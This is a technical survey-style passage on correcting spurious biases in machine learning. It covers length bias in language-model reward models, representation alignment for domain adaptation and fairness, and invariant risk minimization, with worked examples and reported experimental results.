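In a simplified version of their setting, correcting for length can make another bias worse. Suppose the reward is c₁ × length + c₂ × confidence. In the reference model's answers, both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. After training, average confidence is (c₂ + ρc₁)/β. If a developer removes the length term from the reward, average confidence becomes c₂/β, a change of −ρc₁/β.

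If length and confidence are uncorrelated, removing the length bonus doesn't change average confidence. If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, with ρ = −0.5, then removing a length bonus of c₁ = 1 at β = 1 raises average confidence by half a standard deviation, because the bonus had favored longer, less confident answers. The corrected reward gives an answer the same score at any length, so it would pass every paired test for length. We would detect the rise in confidence only by measuring confidence in the trained model's answers.

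Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on the audit distribution cannot reveal it in general. Their theorem constructs four cases with the same audit data, original reward, corrected reward and true reward, where the true reward is what the developers actually want to increase. Only the reference model differs. After training on the corrected reward instead of the original one, the four cases turn out differently:

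- The true reward rises and no other unwanted feature changes.
- The true reward rises, but another unwanted feature changes too.
- Another unwanted feature changes and the true reward does not rise, which is bias substitution.
- The true reward falls although no other unwanted feature changes, which is overcorrection.

Every score an auditor could compute from the audit data is identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer. This includes ranking accuracy, correlations between reward and length, and comparisons across length bins. In the simplified version, this is because ρ describes the reference model's answers, while the audit data may come from other models. An auditor who sampled answers from the reference model could estimate ρ, so the theorem applies most directly to public benchmarks, which use a fixed collection of answers for every developer.

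A companion theorem states that measuring the true reward and every unwanted feature after training is enough to tell the cases apart. This follows almost directly from how the paper defines the cases. In practice, nobody has the true reward or a complete list of unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference models.

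Their own experiment showed the effect in a real language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an existing reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the number of tokens in each answer. They tried three penalty strengths, including zero. Between zero and the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage.

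Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels without the deduction, which shows that the deduction caused the changes. The experiment doesn't show how it caused them, however. Accuracy may have fallen because the answers were shorter, rather than because training had started to favour confidence. A fixed deduction per token also differs from a matching penalty, since it can make a reward favour short answers instead of ignoring length.

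Lamparth and colleagues then tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pooled answers to different prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On a set of maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher after the correction. The two kinds of correlation can disagree because pooled data mix differences between questions with differences between answers, as in the difficulty example. Language models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a pooled correlation near zero is poor evidence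 that they will stop exploiting length.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported enough to show that a method had removed a bias without introducing another. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the survey's own tests. Twelve reported improvements after training but did not measure the other features needed to rule out a new bias, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect on the true reward. This is a demanding standard, and failing to meet it doesn't mean that a method replaced one bias with another.

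Wang and colleagues' work is one of the twelve. Its unconditional penalty improved accuracy on the Yelp and IMDB reviews, but the experiments did not check whether other unwanted features had changed. Lamparth and colleagues could not rule out a failed training run as the cause of the drop in IMDB accuracy under the conditional penalty.

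## Aligned representations in domain adaptation and fairness

The penalties described so far compare a model's final scores. Many methods instead match distributions of the model's representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input before making its prediction. If the representation has the same distribution in two groups, so does every score computed from it. Matching representations, usually called alignment, is therefore a stricter form of marginal matching.

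Alignment became popular in domain adaptation, where a developer has labelled data from one setting but needs a model for another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter. The developer has a large collection of labelled email from existing users (the source domain) and wants to filter the email of a new user (the target domain), who receives different messages and has not labelled any. The nuisance attribute is each message's domain.

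### The bound that motivates alignment

Ben-David and colleagues choose a class of classifiers and prove that every classifier in it satisfies

target error ≤ source error + divergence + joint error,

apart from an allowance for sampling error.

- **Source error** is the share of source examples that the classifier gets wrong. The developer can measure it, because the source has labels.
- **Divergence** measures how different the two domains look to this class. Take two classifiers and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is the largest difference that any two classifiers produce. Estimating it takes no labels. Roughly, the developer trains another classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and the worse it does, the smaller the divergence.
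- **Joint error** is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach. Measuring it requires target labels, which the developer does not have.

To prove the bound, let h be the developer's classifier and h* the one with the lowest total error. Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target is at most their disagreement rate in the source plus the divergence. In the source they disagree only when one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

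If the joint error is large, no classifier works well in both domains, and source labels are of little use for predicting target labels. Ben-David and colleagues focus mainly on cases where it is small, such as when users largely agree on what counts as spam.

Alignment methods are designed to reduce the source error and the divergence together. In adversarial alignment, one network learns a representation that predicts the source labels, while a second network learns to predict each example's domain from that representation. The first network is also trained to make the second one fail. Other methods use an MMD penalty instead. A representation that was the same for every input would be perfectly aligned, but its high source error would rule it out.

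This can fail because of the joint error. When the final classifier uses only the representation, the relevant joint error is the lowest total error that a classifier can reach from the representation alone. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that this error is never lower than the joint error of the full class, and that training can raise it while reducing the other two terms. A developer without target labels would see only the reductions.

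### Perfect alignment, wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct an extreme case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5 and label 0 below. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and label 0 above. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 labels every example in both domains correctly, so the joint error is zero.

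Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so any measure of distance between their input distributions is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. A classifier's output at any given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 1, so a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong about every target example.

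The failure comes from the particular alignment, since another one works perfectly. If we leave the source inputs unchanged and replace each target input x with 1 − x, the target inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5, just like the source inputs.

| Alignment | Source x becomes | Target x becomes | Target input placed with source input −0.25 | Their labels (source, target) | Lowest total error |
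|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifts | x + 1 | x − 1 | 1.75 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Reflection | x | 1 − x | 1.25 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Under both alignments, the distance between the domains is zero and a classifier can reach zero source error. A training objective made of these two quantities therefore gives the reflection no advantage. The alignments differ only in which source inputs they match with which target inputs. This is the coupling problem again, with pairs of points from two domains in place of two versions of one résumé. Here a single labelled target example would be enough to identify the bad alignment.

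Johansson and colleagues get the same result without an odd transformation, in an example where the developer only chooses which of two measurements to keep. Each measurement on its own is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both domains, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Keeping either one gives perfect alignment and perfect predictions of the source labels. On the target, however, a classifier that keeps the second measurement is always right, and one that keeps the first is always wrong. So even though the labelling rule is the same in both domains and a perfect aligned representation exists, the developer cannot identify it from the available data.

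Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, locate the failure by splitting the target loss exactly into three parts: the source loss, the change that occurs because some representation values are more common in the target than in the source, and the change that occurs because the same value goes with different labels in the two domains. Adversarial alignment addresses the second part but not the third, while invariant risk minimization does the reverse.

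This also explains why alignment sometimes works well. In a standard test, the source is MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and the target is MNIST-M, which places the digits over colour photographs. According to figures cited by Johansson and colleagues, training on the source alone gives a target accuracy of more than 55%, using unlabelled target images raises it above 80%, and training on target labels gives more than 95%. Wu and colleagues argue that the shape of the digit is the only useful feature the two sets of images share, so a representation that aligns them has to rely on it. They show the same effect by changing the example with two measurements so that the first is always 0 in the target. A representation that kept the first measurement would then be distributed differently in the two domains, and only the second would align them.

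### Labels that occur at different rates

Alignment has a further cost if a label is more common in one domain than in the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that for two-valued labels

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_representation)²,

provided that D_labels is at least as large as D_representation. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. D_labels compares the true labels in the two domains, and D_representation compares the representations. The proof uses the fact that computing predictions from a representation cannot increase the distance between the domains. If the representations are close, the predictions must be close, and if the true labels are further apart than that, some predictions must be wrong.

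Suppose that 30% of source labels and 70% of target labels are 1. With perfect alignment, the formula gives a minimum total error of about 0.06. This bound is far from tight, since the counting argument used earlier for clothing reviews gives a minimum of 0.4. Using a different transformation in each domain, as some methods do, does not avoid the bound.

In the example with the two shifts, half of the labels are 1 in both domains, so the formula gives a minimum of zero even though the errors add up to 1. Equal label rates therefore remove one obstacle to alignment but do not solve the pairing problem.

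Zhao and colleagues trained adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. In four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the sets also differ in how the digits look.

Johansson and colleagues isolated the effect of label rates by using MNIST as the source and MNIST with some digits removed as the target. A model trained on the source alone should do well, because every kind of target image also occurs in the source. Adversarially aligned models got steadily worse as more digits were removed. If the target contains no zeros, perfect alignment requires the source's zeros to share representation values with other digits in the target. With MNIST-M as the target, alignment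 helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

They then froze the aligned representations and refitted only the final step, using target labels. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on labelled target data. The representation therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the target digits, but the original final step, trained on source data, used that information incorrectly.

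### Overlap and lost information

Johansson and colleagues argue that equal distributions are often unnecessary. If the labelling rule is the same in both domains and every kind of target input also occurs in the source, a developer can correct for the difference between domains by reweighting the source data, without changing the representation. For example, if newsletters make up 10% of the source email and 50% of the target email, the developer can count each source newsletter five times. Reweighting becomes unreliable when a kind of input that is common in the target is very rare in the source, and impossible when it never occurs there.

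Distances such as MMD do not measure this kind of overlap. In one of their examples, the source covers the whole target, but the MMD is fairly large. In another, the source misses part of the target, but the MMD is smaller. The second problem would look easier judging by the MMD, although only the first can be solved from the data without further assumptions.

Alignment can also discard information by giving different inputs the same representation. Suppose a representation does not distinguish genuine invoices, which are never spam, from fake ones, which always are. If 90% of invoices are fake in the source and 10% are fake in the target, the best label for an invoice's representation is "spam" in the source and "not spam" in the target, even though the labelling rule for the original messages is the same in both. Johansson and colleagues derive a bound with a separate term for this loss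 of information. The term also cannot be measured without target labels, but it is zero if the original input can be recovered from the representation, so they suggest training the representation to allow approximate reconstruction. However, a representation that allows full reconstruction cannot make domains overlap if the original inputs did not.

### Matching representations across groups of people

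Fairness researchers have used the same methods with demographic groups in place of domains. They usually have labels for every group, which makes conditional matching possible. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) compared conditional and unconditional matching on seven tasks. Five used tabular data to predict income, occupation, local crime rates, credit default and reoffending. The other two used chest X-rays to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and an enlarged heart.

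Matching a representation's marginal distribution across groups gives demographic parity, and matching its distribution conditional on the label gives equalized odds. Demographic parity limits accuracy in the same way that marginal matching does in domain adaptation. The error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates (the share of each group with a positive label). This bound applies only to the sum, so one group may have all of the errors.

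For their main comparison, Parikh and colleagues removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. In the Dutch census data, this left 20% of women and 62% of men in high-level occupations, so under parity the error rates for women and men must add up to at least 0.42.

The table shows the results on these data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The three gaps are differences between the sexes. The parity gap is the difference in the share of positive predictions, the equalized-odds gap is the difference in error rates among people with the same true label, and the precision gap is the difference in how often a positive prediction is correct.

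| Training | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap | Precision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Marginal matching | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Conditional matching | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Marginal matching nearly eliminated the parity gap, but it made the equalized-odds gap six times as large and the model much less accurate. With the original base rates of 33% and 63%, the bound requires the two error rates to add up to at least about 0.3, but under marginal matching they added up to 0.70. Part of the excess came from aligning the whole representation. Aligning only the final scores made the parity gap just as small and gave an AUROC of 0.81, although the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26.

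Conditional matching kept the AUROC within 0.03 of ordinary training on all five tabular tasks. It reduced the equalized-odds gap on four of them, for example from 0.28 to 0.08 for income and from 0.15 to 0.04 for reoffending. On the crime data, which had very few examples in one group, the gap rose from 0.20 to 0.28. A weaker penalty that equalizes only the average score within each label brought the averages together but did not reduce the equalized-odds gap, because the distributions still differed in other ways.

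Marginal matching did less harm on the X-ray tasks, where the base rates were closer (21% of women and 31% of men had edema). At the strongest setting, it lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 and roughly halved the equalized-odds gaps, from 0.10 to 0.05 for edema and from 0.09 to 0.05 for an enlarged heart. A moderate setting reduced the gaps further, to 0.02 and 0.01. A penalty may first remove an unnecessary dependence on sex and then, as it gets stronger, push the error rates apart in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example with sentiment and clothing.

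In another test, Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on populations with increasingly unequal rates, keeping the distribution within each label and group fixed. With marginal matching, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional matching, the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32, but the equalized-odds gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03. A group's overall distribution is a mixture of its positive and negative cases, so it changes when their proportions change. Conditional matching compares people within each label, where those proportions have no effect.

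These experiments also show that a small fairness gap, or one classifier's failure to identify the group, is weak evidence that a representation is aligned. After adversarial training on the X-rays, the equalized-odds gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, but other classifiers could still recover the patient's sex from the representation with an AUROC of about 0.95. Some other methods removed nearly all the information about sex that a linear classifier could find, but nonlinear classifiers still recovered sex with an AUROC above 0.8.

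### How parity training can treat similar people differently

A network can equalize selection rates between genders by no longer using features related to gender, or by inferring each person's gender and adjusting the score to compensate. Equal rates alone do not show which method it used. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) found that image classifiers trained for demographic parity often used the second.

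They used photographs of celebrities with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "attractive". To make predictions more equal across two groups, they penalized the squared difference between the groups' average scores, which is the MMD with a linear kernel. For each of 72 combinations of a label to predict and an attribute to protect, they trained networks with 12 penalty strengths. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could recover the protected attribute from the last layer. In 71 of the 72 combinations, accuracy tended to rise with the strength of the penalty, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When networks predicted "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%.

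To see how the networks used this information, the researchers trained another network with two outputs: an ordinary score f(x) for attractiveness and a prediction g(x) of gender. They combined these into

f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂,

and chose a₁ and a₂ to reproduce the decisions of a parity-trained network. The fit was about as good as the agreement between two parity-trained networks that started from different random seeds. The parity-trained network therefore behaved much like an ordinary classifier that adds a bonus for one gender. If men get a bonus of 1 and the pass mark is 0, a man and a woman who both have an ordinary score of −0.5 receive different decisions.

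Lohaus and colleagues then replaced g(x) for each person with the median value for the other gender and left f(x) unchanged. With the strongest penalties, the replacement changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with about 7% when they retrained the network with a new seed. When they enforced parity by altering some training labels instead of adding a penalty, the replacement changed up to 35%. In a task where the penalty reduced the parity gap only from 0.15 to 0.10, few decisions changed, and they could not tell whether the network was treating the groups differently.

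The 30% comes from swapping only the inferred gender in a formula that approximates the network, so it is not a flip rate for pairs of photographs. A photograph of the same person with a different gender would change f(x) as well. A bonus could in principle cancel that change, as the premium X − A did in the insurance example, but it would have to be right for each person, and parity training adjusts only the group averages. The dispute over whether parity implies counterfactual fairness also depends on how f(x) would change for each person, which is unknown.

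United States law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (harming a group through a rule that looks neutral). Since 1991, federal law has prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a parity-trained network can implicitly apply different cutoffs to different groups, and that many uses of such networks are therefore likely to be unlawful. They acknowledge that biased labels offer a possible defence, because a man and a woman with the same ordinary score may then not be in similar positions, and treating them alike is not obviously right. Legal scholars they cite disagree about whether using group membership only during training is legally safer than adjusting scores afterwards.

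Lohaus and colleagues did not study methods that align representations. They do not expect their result to hold for those methods, because a well-aligned last layer contains no information about the group, but they leave open whether earlier layers do. Group membership can still affect a person's score, as in the earlier example of standardizing test results within each group. Membership cannot be inferred from the standardized scores, but two people from different groups with the same test result get different scores. The two shifts in the domain example work in the same way, since the direction of the shift depends on the domain.

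Conditional matching can cause this too. Parikh and colleagues consider a disease that is typically more severe in one group. To match the distributions among sick patients, the representation has to place a severe case from one group with a milder case from the other. A doctor who relied on it could not tell how ill a patient was without knowing the group.

### When alignment still helps

Parikh and colleagues still see some use for alignment, but they recommend avoiding marginal matching unless the base rates are nearly equal, and they consider mild penalties more useful than complete alignment. In their experiments, ordinary training encoded group membership more strongly than the tasks required, and conditional matching removed some of this with little loss of accuracy. When labels are available, they see no reason to prefer marginal matching to conditional matching. That judgment suits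 someone who wants equal error rates. Someone who must equalize selection rates can often do so by setting decision thresholds after training, without aligning the representation, though thresholds that differ by group make the legal problem explicit.

Domain adaptation remains the clearest case for marginal alignment, because matching within each label is impossible without target labels. Alignment is most likely to work when labels occur at similar rates in both domains and when, as with the digits on photographs, only the right features can make the domains look alike. Even a small labelled sample from the target makes it possible to check whether it has worked. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to train on such a sample together with the source data, giving the target examples more weight the further apart the domains are.

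## Invariant risk minimization and what it keeps constant

Alignment gives a representation the same distribution in every data source, but inputs with the same representation can still have different labels in different sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the relationship between representation and label constant instead. The method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses labelled data from several sources, called environments, to look for a representation for which the same final classifier works best in every environment.

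The motivating example in "Invariant Risk Minimization" is a model that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a model can learn to recognise pasture and then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. If the two sets are kept separate instead of pooled, a developer can see that the background is not equally informative in both, while the animal's shape may be. The developer has to record where each photograph came from but not what its background is, whereas the MMD penalties need a value of the nuisance attribute for every example.

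### The objective and its practical version

Write Φ for the representation, w for the classifier that uses it, and Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e. IRM minimizes the total loss

Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ),

subject to the constraint that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label at each value of the representation. The constraint therefore requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them.

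Enforcing this exactly is hard, because each candidate representation requires a separate search for the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a simpler version, IRMv1. It treats the model's output as the representation and a single number w, fixed at 1, as the classifier. The training loss is

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when multiplying all the outputs by a constant would not reduce the loss in that environment.

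### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red if its resulting label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The digit predicts it correctly 75% of the time in all three environments.

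A small calculation shows how the penalty separates the two features. If the labels are coded as 1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, a model that outputs c for red images and −c for green ones does best at c = 0.6 in the first training environment and c = 0.8 in the second. At the compromise c = 0.7, the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is positive. A model that outputs c for high digits and −c for low ones does best at c = 0.5 in both environments, where both derivatives are zero.

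| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment | Implied minimum flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% | 94% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% | 5% |
| Ordinary, on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 1% |

The accuracies are from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of training images and 10% of test images, and is otherwise unrelated to the digit. The drop in accuracy from training to test is therefore 0.75 times the difference between a model's accuracy when colour agrees with the label and when it doesn't. This difference is the smallest share of predictions that could change when the images are recoloured. The model trained on grey images cannot respond to colour, so its 1% reflects chance or memorized training labels. For IRMv1, the true share could be well above 5%, because changes towards and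 away from the correct label cancel in this calculation.

### Why the relationship and the distribution can conflict

Marginal and conditional alignment constrain the distribution of Φ(X), while IRM constrains the average label at each value of Φ(X). In the experiment above, a representation that records only whether the digit is high satisfies all three conditions, because digits and labels occur at the same rates in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that conditional alignment could have solved this task equally well.

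Suppose instead that high digits make up 50% of the images in one environment and 90% in another. In both, 75% of high digits still have label 1, so IRM allows the model to use the digit. Marginal alignment does not, because the share of high digits differs between the environments. Conditional alignment does not either, because high digits make up 75% of the images with label 1 in the first environment and 96% in the second.

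In an appendix, Arjovsky and colleagues argue generally against both kinds of alignment. Their argument against marginal alignment relies on the problem of unequal label rates described earlier. They take a source in which half the labels are positive and a target in which 90% are, and conclude that target accuracy can be at most 20%. But with these rates, a classifier that is perfect on the source can be up to 60% accurate on the target.

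For conditional alignment, they consider problems in which only the frequencies of the inputs change, so the unmodified input already satisfies IRM. They show that for almost every pair of input distributions, conditional alignment rules out every informative representation.

### Neither kind of invariance implies the other

Two variations on the coloured digits separate invariance across environments from counterfactual invariance to colour.

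In one variation, the colour indicates the wrong label in 10% of images in every environment, and the digit does so in 25%. The relationship between image and label is the same in every environment, so the IRM constraint excludes nothing. The most accurate rule always predicts the label that the colour indicates, even when the digit indicates the other one. This rule satisfies IRM, but recolouring an image always reverses its prediction.

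In the other, the digit predicts the wrong label for 10% of images in the first environment and 30% in the second, while colour predicts the wrong label for 20% in both. A model that uses only the digit is counterfactually invariant to colour, but it violates the IRM constraint because high digits have label 1 in 90% of cases in the first environment and 70% in the second. Colour satisfies the constraint, and no other informative representation of these two features does. IRM would therefore discard the digit and keep the colour.

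IRM removes features whose relationship with the label varies between the available environments. The data determine whether these include the attribute a developer wants the model to ignore.

### How the practical version departs from the full objective

Even when colour's reliability differs between the training environments, IRMv1 can fail to remove its influence. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two bits, one for the digit class and one for the colour. The digit bit gives the wrong label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The table gives the scores for high digits (those for low digits mirror them) and the loss, which is half the squared error.

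| Method | Score, red high digit | Score, green high digit | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with only the rescaling condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The last row comes from requiring the derivative in IRMv1 to be exactly zero in both environments. Rescaling these scores would not improve them in either environment, but they still violate the full constraint. Green high digits all score 0.29, while their average label is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second. The derivative is still zero because it is taken with respect to a single multiplier for all scores, so the errors at different scores offset one another.

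All three models make the same decisions because the sign of the score always follows the digit, so their flip rate for colour is zero. But recolouring a high digit changes its score by 0.66 in the last row, compared with 0.49 under ordinary training. Training meant to remove the effect of colour therefore made the scores more sensitive to it. Kamath and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

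Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that adding a penalty on the variance of the loss across environments fixes this family of two-bit problems. Here the penalty favours full IRM, which has equal training losses, over the last row, which has unequal ones. The fix relies on the digit being equally reliable in every environment. If label noise varied between environments, a model that used only the digit would also have unequal losses.

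### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments the full constraint needs. In their model, the label determines the averages of two groups of normally distributed features. For a given label, the averages of the invariant features are the same in every environment, while those of the environmental features vary.

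Suppose the environmental features are the greenness and brightness of the background, both with variance 1. In the first environment, they average 3 and 1 for cows, and −3 and −1 for camels. In the second, they average 1 and 3 for cows, and −1 and −3 for camels. Each feature is more informative in one environment than in the other, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies the constraint. It would fail in a third environment where the averages for cows were both −1. Including that environment in training would rule out the sum.

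In general, each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and each environmental feature adds one unknown. When the input is a linear mixture of the features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is the solution to IRM if and only if there are more environments than environmental features. Otherwise, barring degenerate cases, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss. If those features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only them can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best invariant one. Photographs may have thousands of environmental features, and few data sets have that many environments.

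When the mixture need not be linear, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" constructs a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features of variance 1, such a predictor can differ from the best invariant predictor on at most about 4 in a million training inputs, so the penalty is close to zero. With two training environments and a test environment whose feature averages lie about 3.4 standard deviations per feature from theirs, it agrees with an ordinarily trained predictor on about 98% of test inputs. If the environmental features also point strongly enough to the wrong label, it is wrong on nearly all test inputs.

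This proves that such a predictor exists, though gradient descent may never find one. If it did, a developer could not tell it from an invariant predictor by its low training loss and near-zero penalty.

### What environment invariance identifies

Work from 2026 has shifted from whether IRM succeeds to what any environment-based method could find. David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, concedes in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ordinary training "was limited". One reason Lopez-Paz gives is that each label supplies only a few bits of information, which leaves many mechanisms possible.

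*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) considers sets of measured variables rather than learned representations. A set is invariant if the distribution of the label, given the variables in the set, is the same in every environment. The main theorem assumes that the environments do not change how the label arises from its direct causes. It also assumes that they differ enough to make the label's conditional distribution vary for any set that contains an effect of the label or omits a direct cause. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the direct causes and no effects.

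| Role of the attribute | Invariant sets that contain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the label | All | Names, if recruiters everywhere favour men's names |
| Effect of the label | None | The colour of the digits |
| Neither | Some, but not the smallest | Sex, if it affects hiring only through experience |

The most troubling case for fairness is when a sensitive feature directly causes the outcome. If past recruiters discriminated by name in the same way at every company, then the name helps explain hiring decisions at every company, and every invariant set of features includes it. A model can therefore reproduce this discrimination and still be invariant across environments.

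Leaving an attribute out of the invariant set does not guarantee counterfactual invariance to that attribute either. In the last row of the table, the smallest invariant set contains experience but not sex. Changing an applicant's sex would still change their experience and therefore their score, just as a driver's race affected an insurance premium through the colour of the car.

Testing for invariance with finite data is also difficult. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs wrongly rejected an invariant set 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. The design Patel adopted had a lower false rejection rate, but it was still above 5%.

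### When removing a spurious correlation is learnable

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, ask how much data and computation the search takes. They split the input into an invariant part and a spurious part, and measure how much the spurious part's behaviour differs between environments. In a linear model where the label shifts the spurious features, no amount of data identifies the invariant part if those shifts are the same in every environment. If the shifts differ in enough directions, the sample size needed per environment is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

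Computation can be an obstacle even when there is enough data. Zhou and colleagues construct problems, some with only two environments, that exhaustive search can solve from a moderate number of samples but no efficient algorithm can. The result concerns worst cases and depends on an unproved assumption about how hard it is to find sparse patterns. They also list structures that make efficient recovery possible, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between environments.

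They compared ordinary training with IRM on the coloured digits, celebrity photographs (predicting blond hair, with sex as the spurious feature) and the Waterbirds images. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Data | Ordinary, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | Ordinary, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 61% | 76% | 84% |
| Celebrities | 76% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
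| Waterbirds | 68% | 74% | 84% | 86% |

Increasing data diversity raised accuracy more than switching to IRM did. For the two photograph tasks, however, the high-diversity setting also had a weaker spurious correlation, which would make them easier for any method.

Zhou and colleagues suggest checking whether the training environments are diverse enough before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. Their check computes the correlation between the label and each feature, or each number in a trained model's representation, in every environment, then takes the range from lowest to highest. In the two training environments of the coloured digits, colour has correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, a range of 0.2, and the digit has 0.5 in both, a range of 0. If the typical range is small, they recommend collecting data from more varied sources rather than more data from similar ones.

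### Making environments from one data set

A developer with only one source might try to create the missing variety. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, do this by reweighting the data according to the model's predictions, for example giving more weight to cases with low predicted values. They assume that the outcome equals a causal function of the inputs plus noise that is independent of that function's value. The causal function then has the same average squared error at every predicted value, so no such reweighting changes its loss. Their penalty measures how far a model departs from this property.

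Functions other than the causal one can also have this property. To single out the causal function, Yang and colleagues must also assume that the predictions of every function with the property are uncorrelated with the noise in the outcome. This assumption cannot be tested with data from one source.

A regression example from the original IRM paper shows that synthetic environments can fail to rule out a non-causal predictor. Let X₁ be normal with variance v, let Y be X₁ plus noise of variance v, and let X₂ be Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ is the cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect. With v = 10, ordinary least squares predicts Y as 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, with a squared error of 0.9, compared with 10 for the causal rule, Y = X₁. Because all the variables are jointly normal, the least-squares rule has the same error at every predicted value. It therefore passes the test, and it has the lower loss,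 so the method selects it at any penalty strength. A real second environment with v = 20 would reveal the problem, because the least-squares weights change to 0.05 and 0.95 while the causal rule stays the same.

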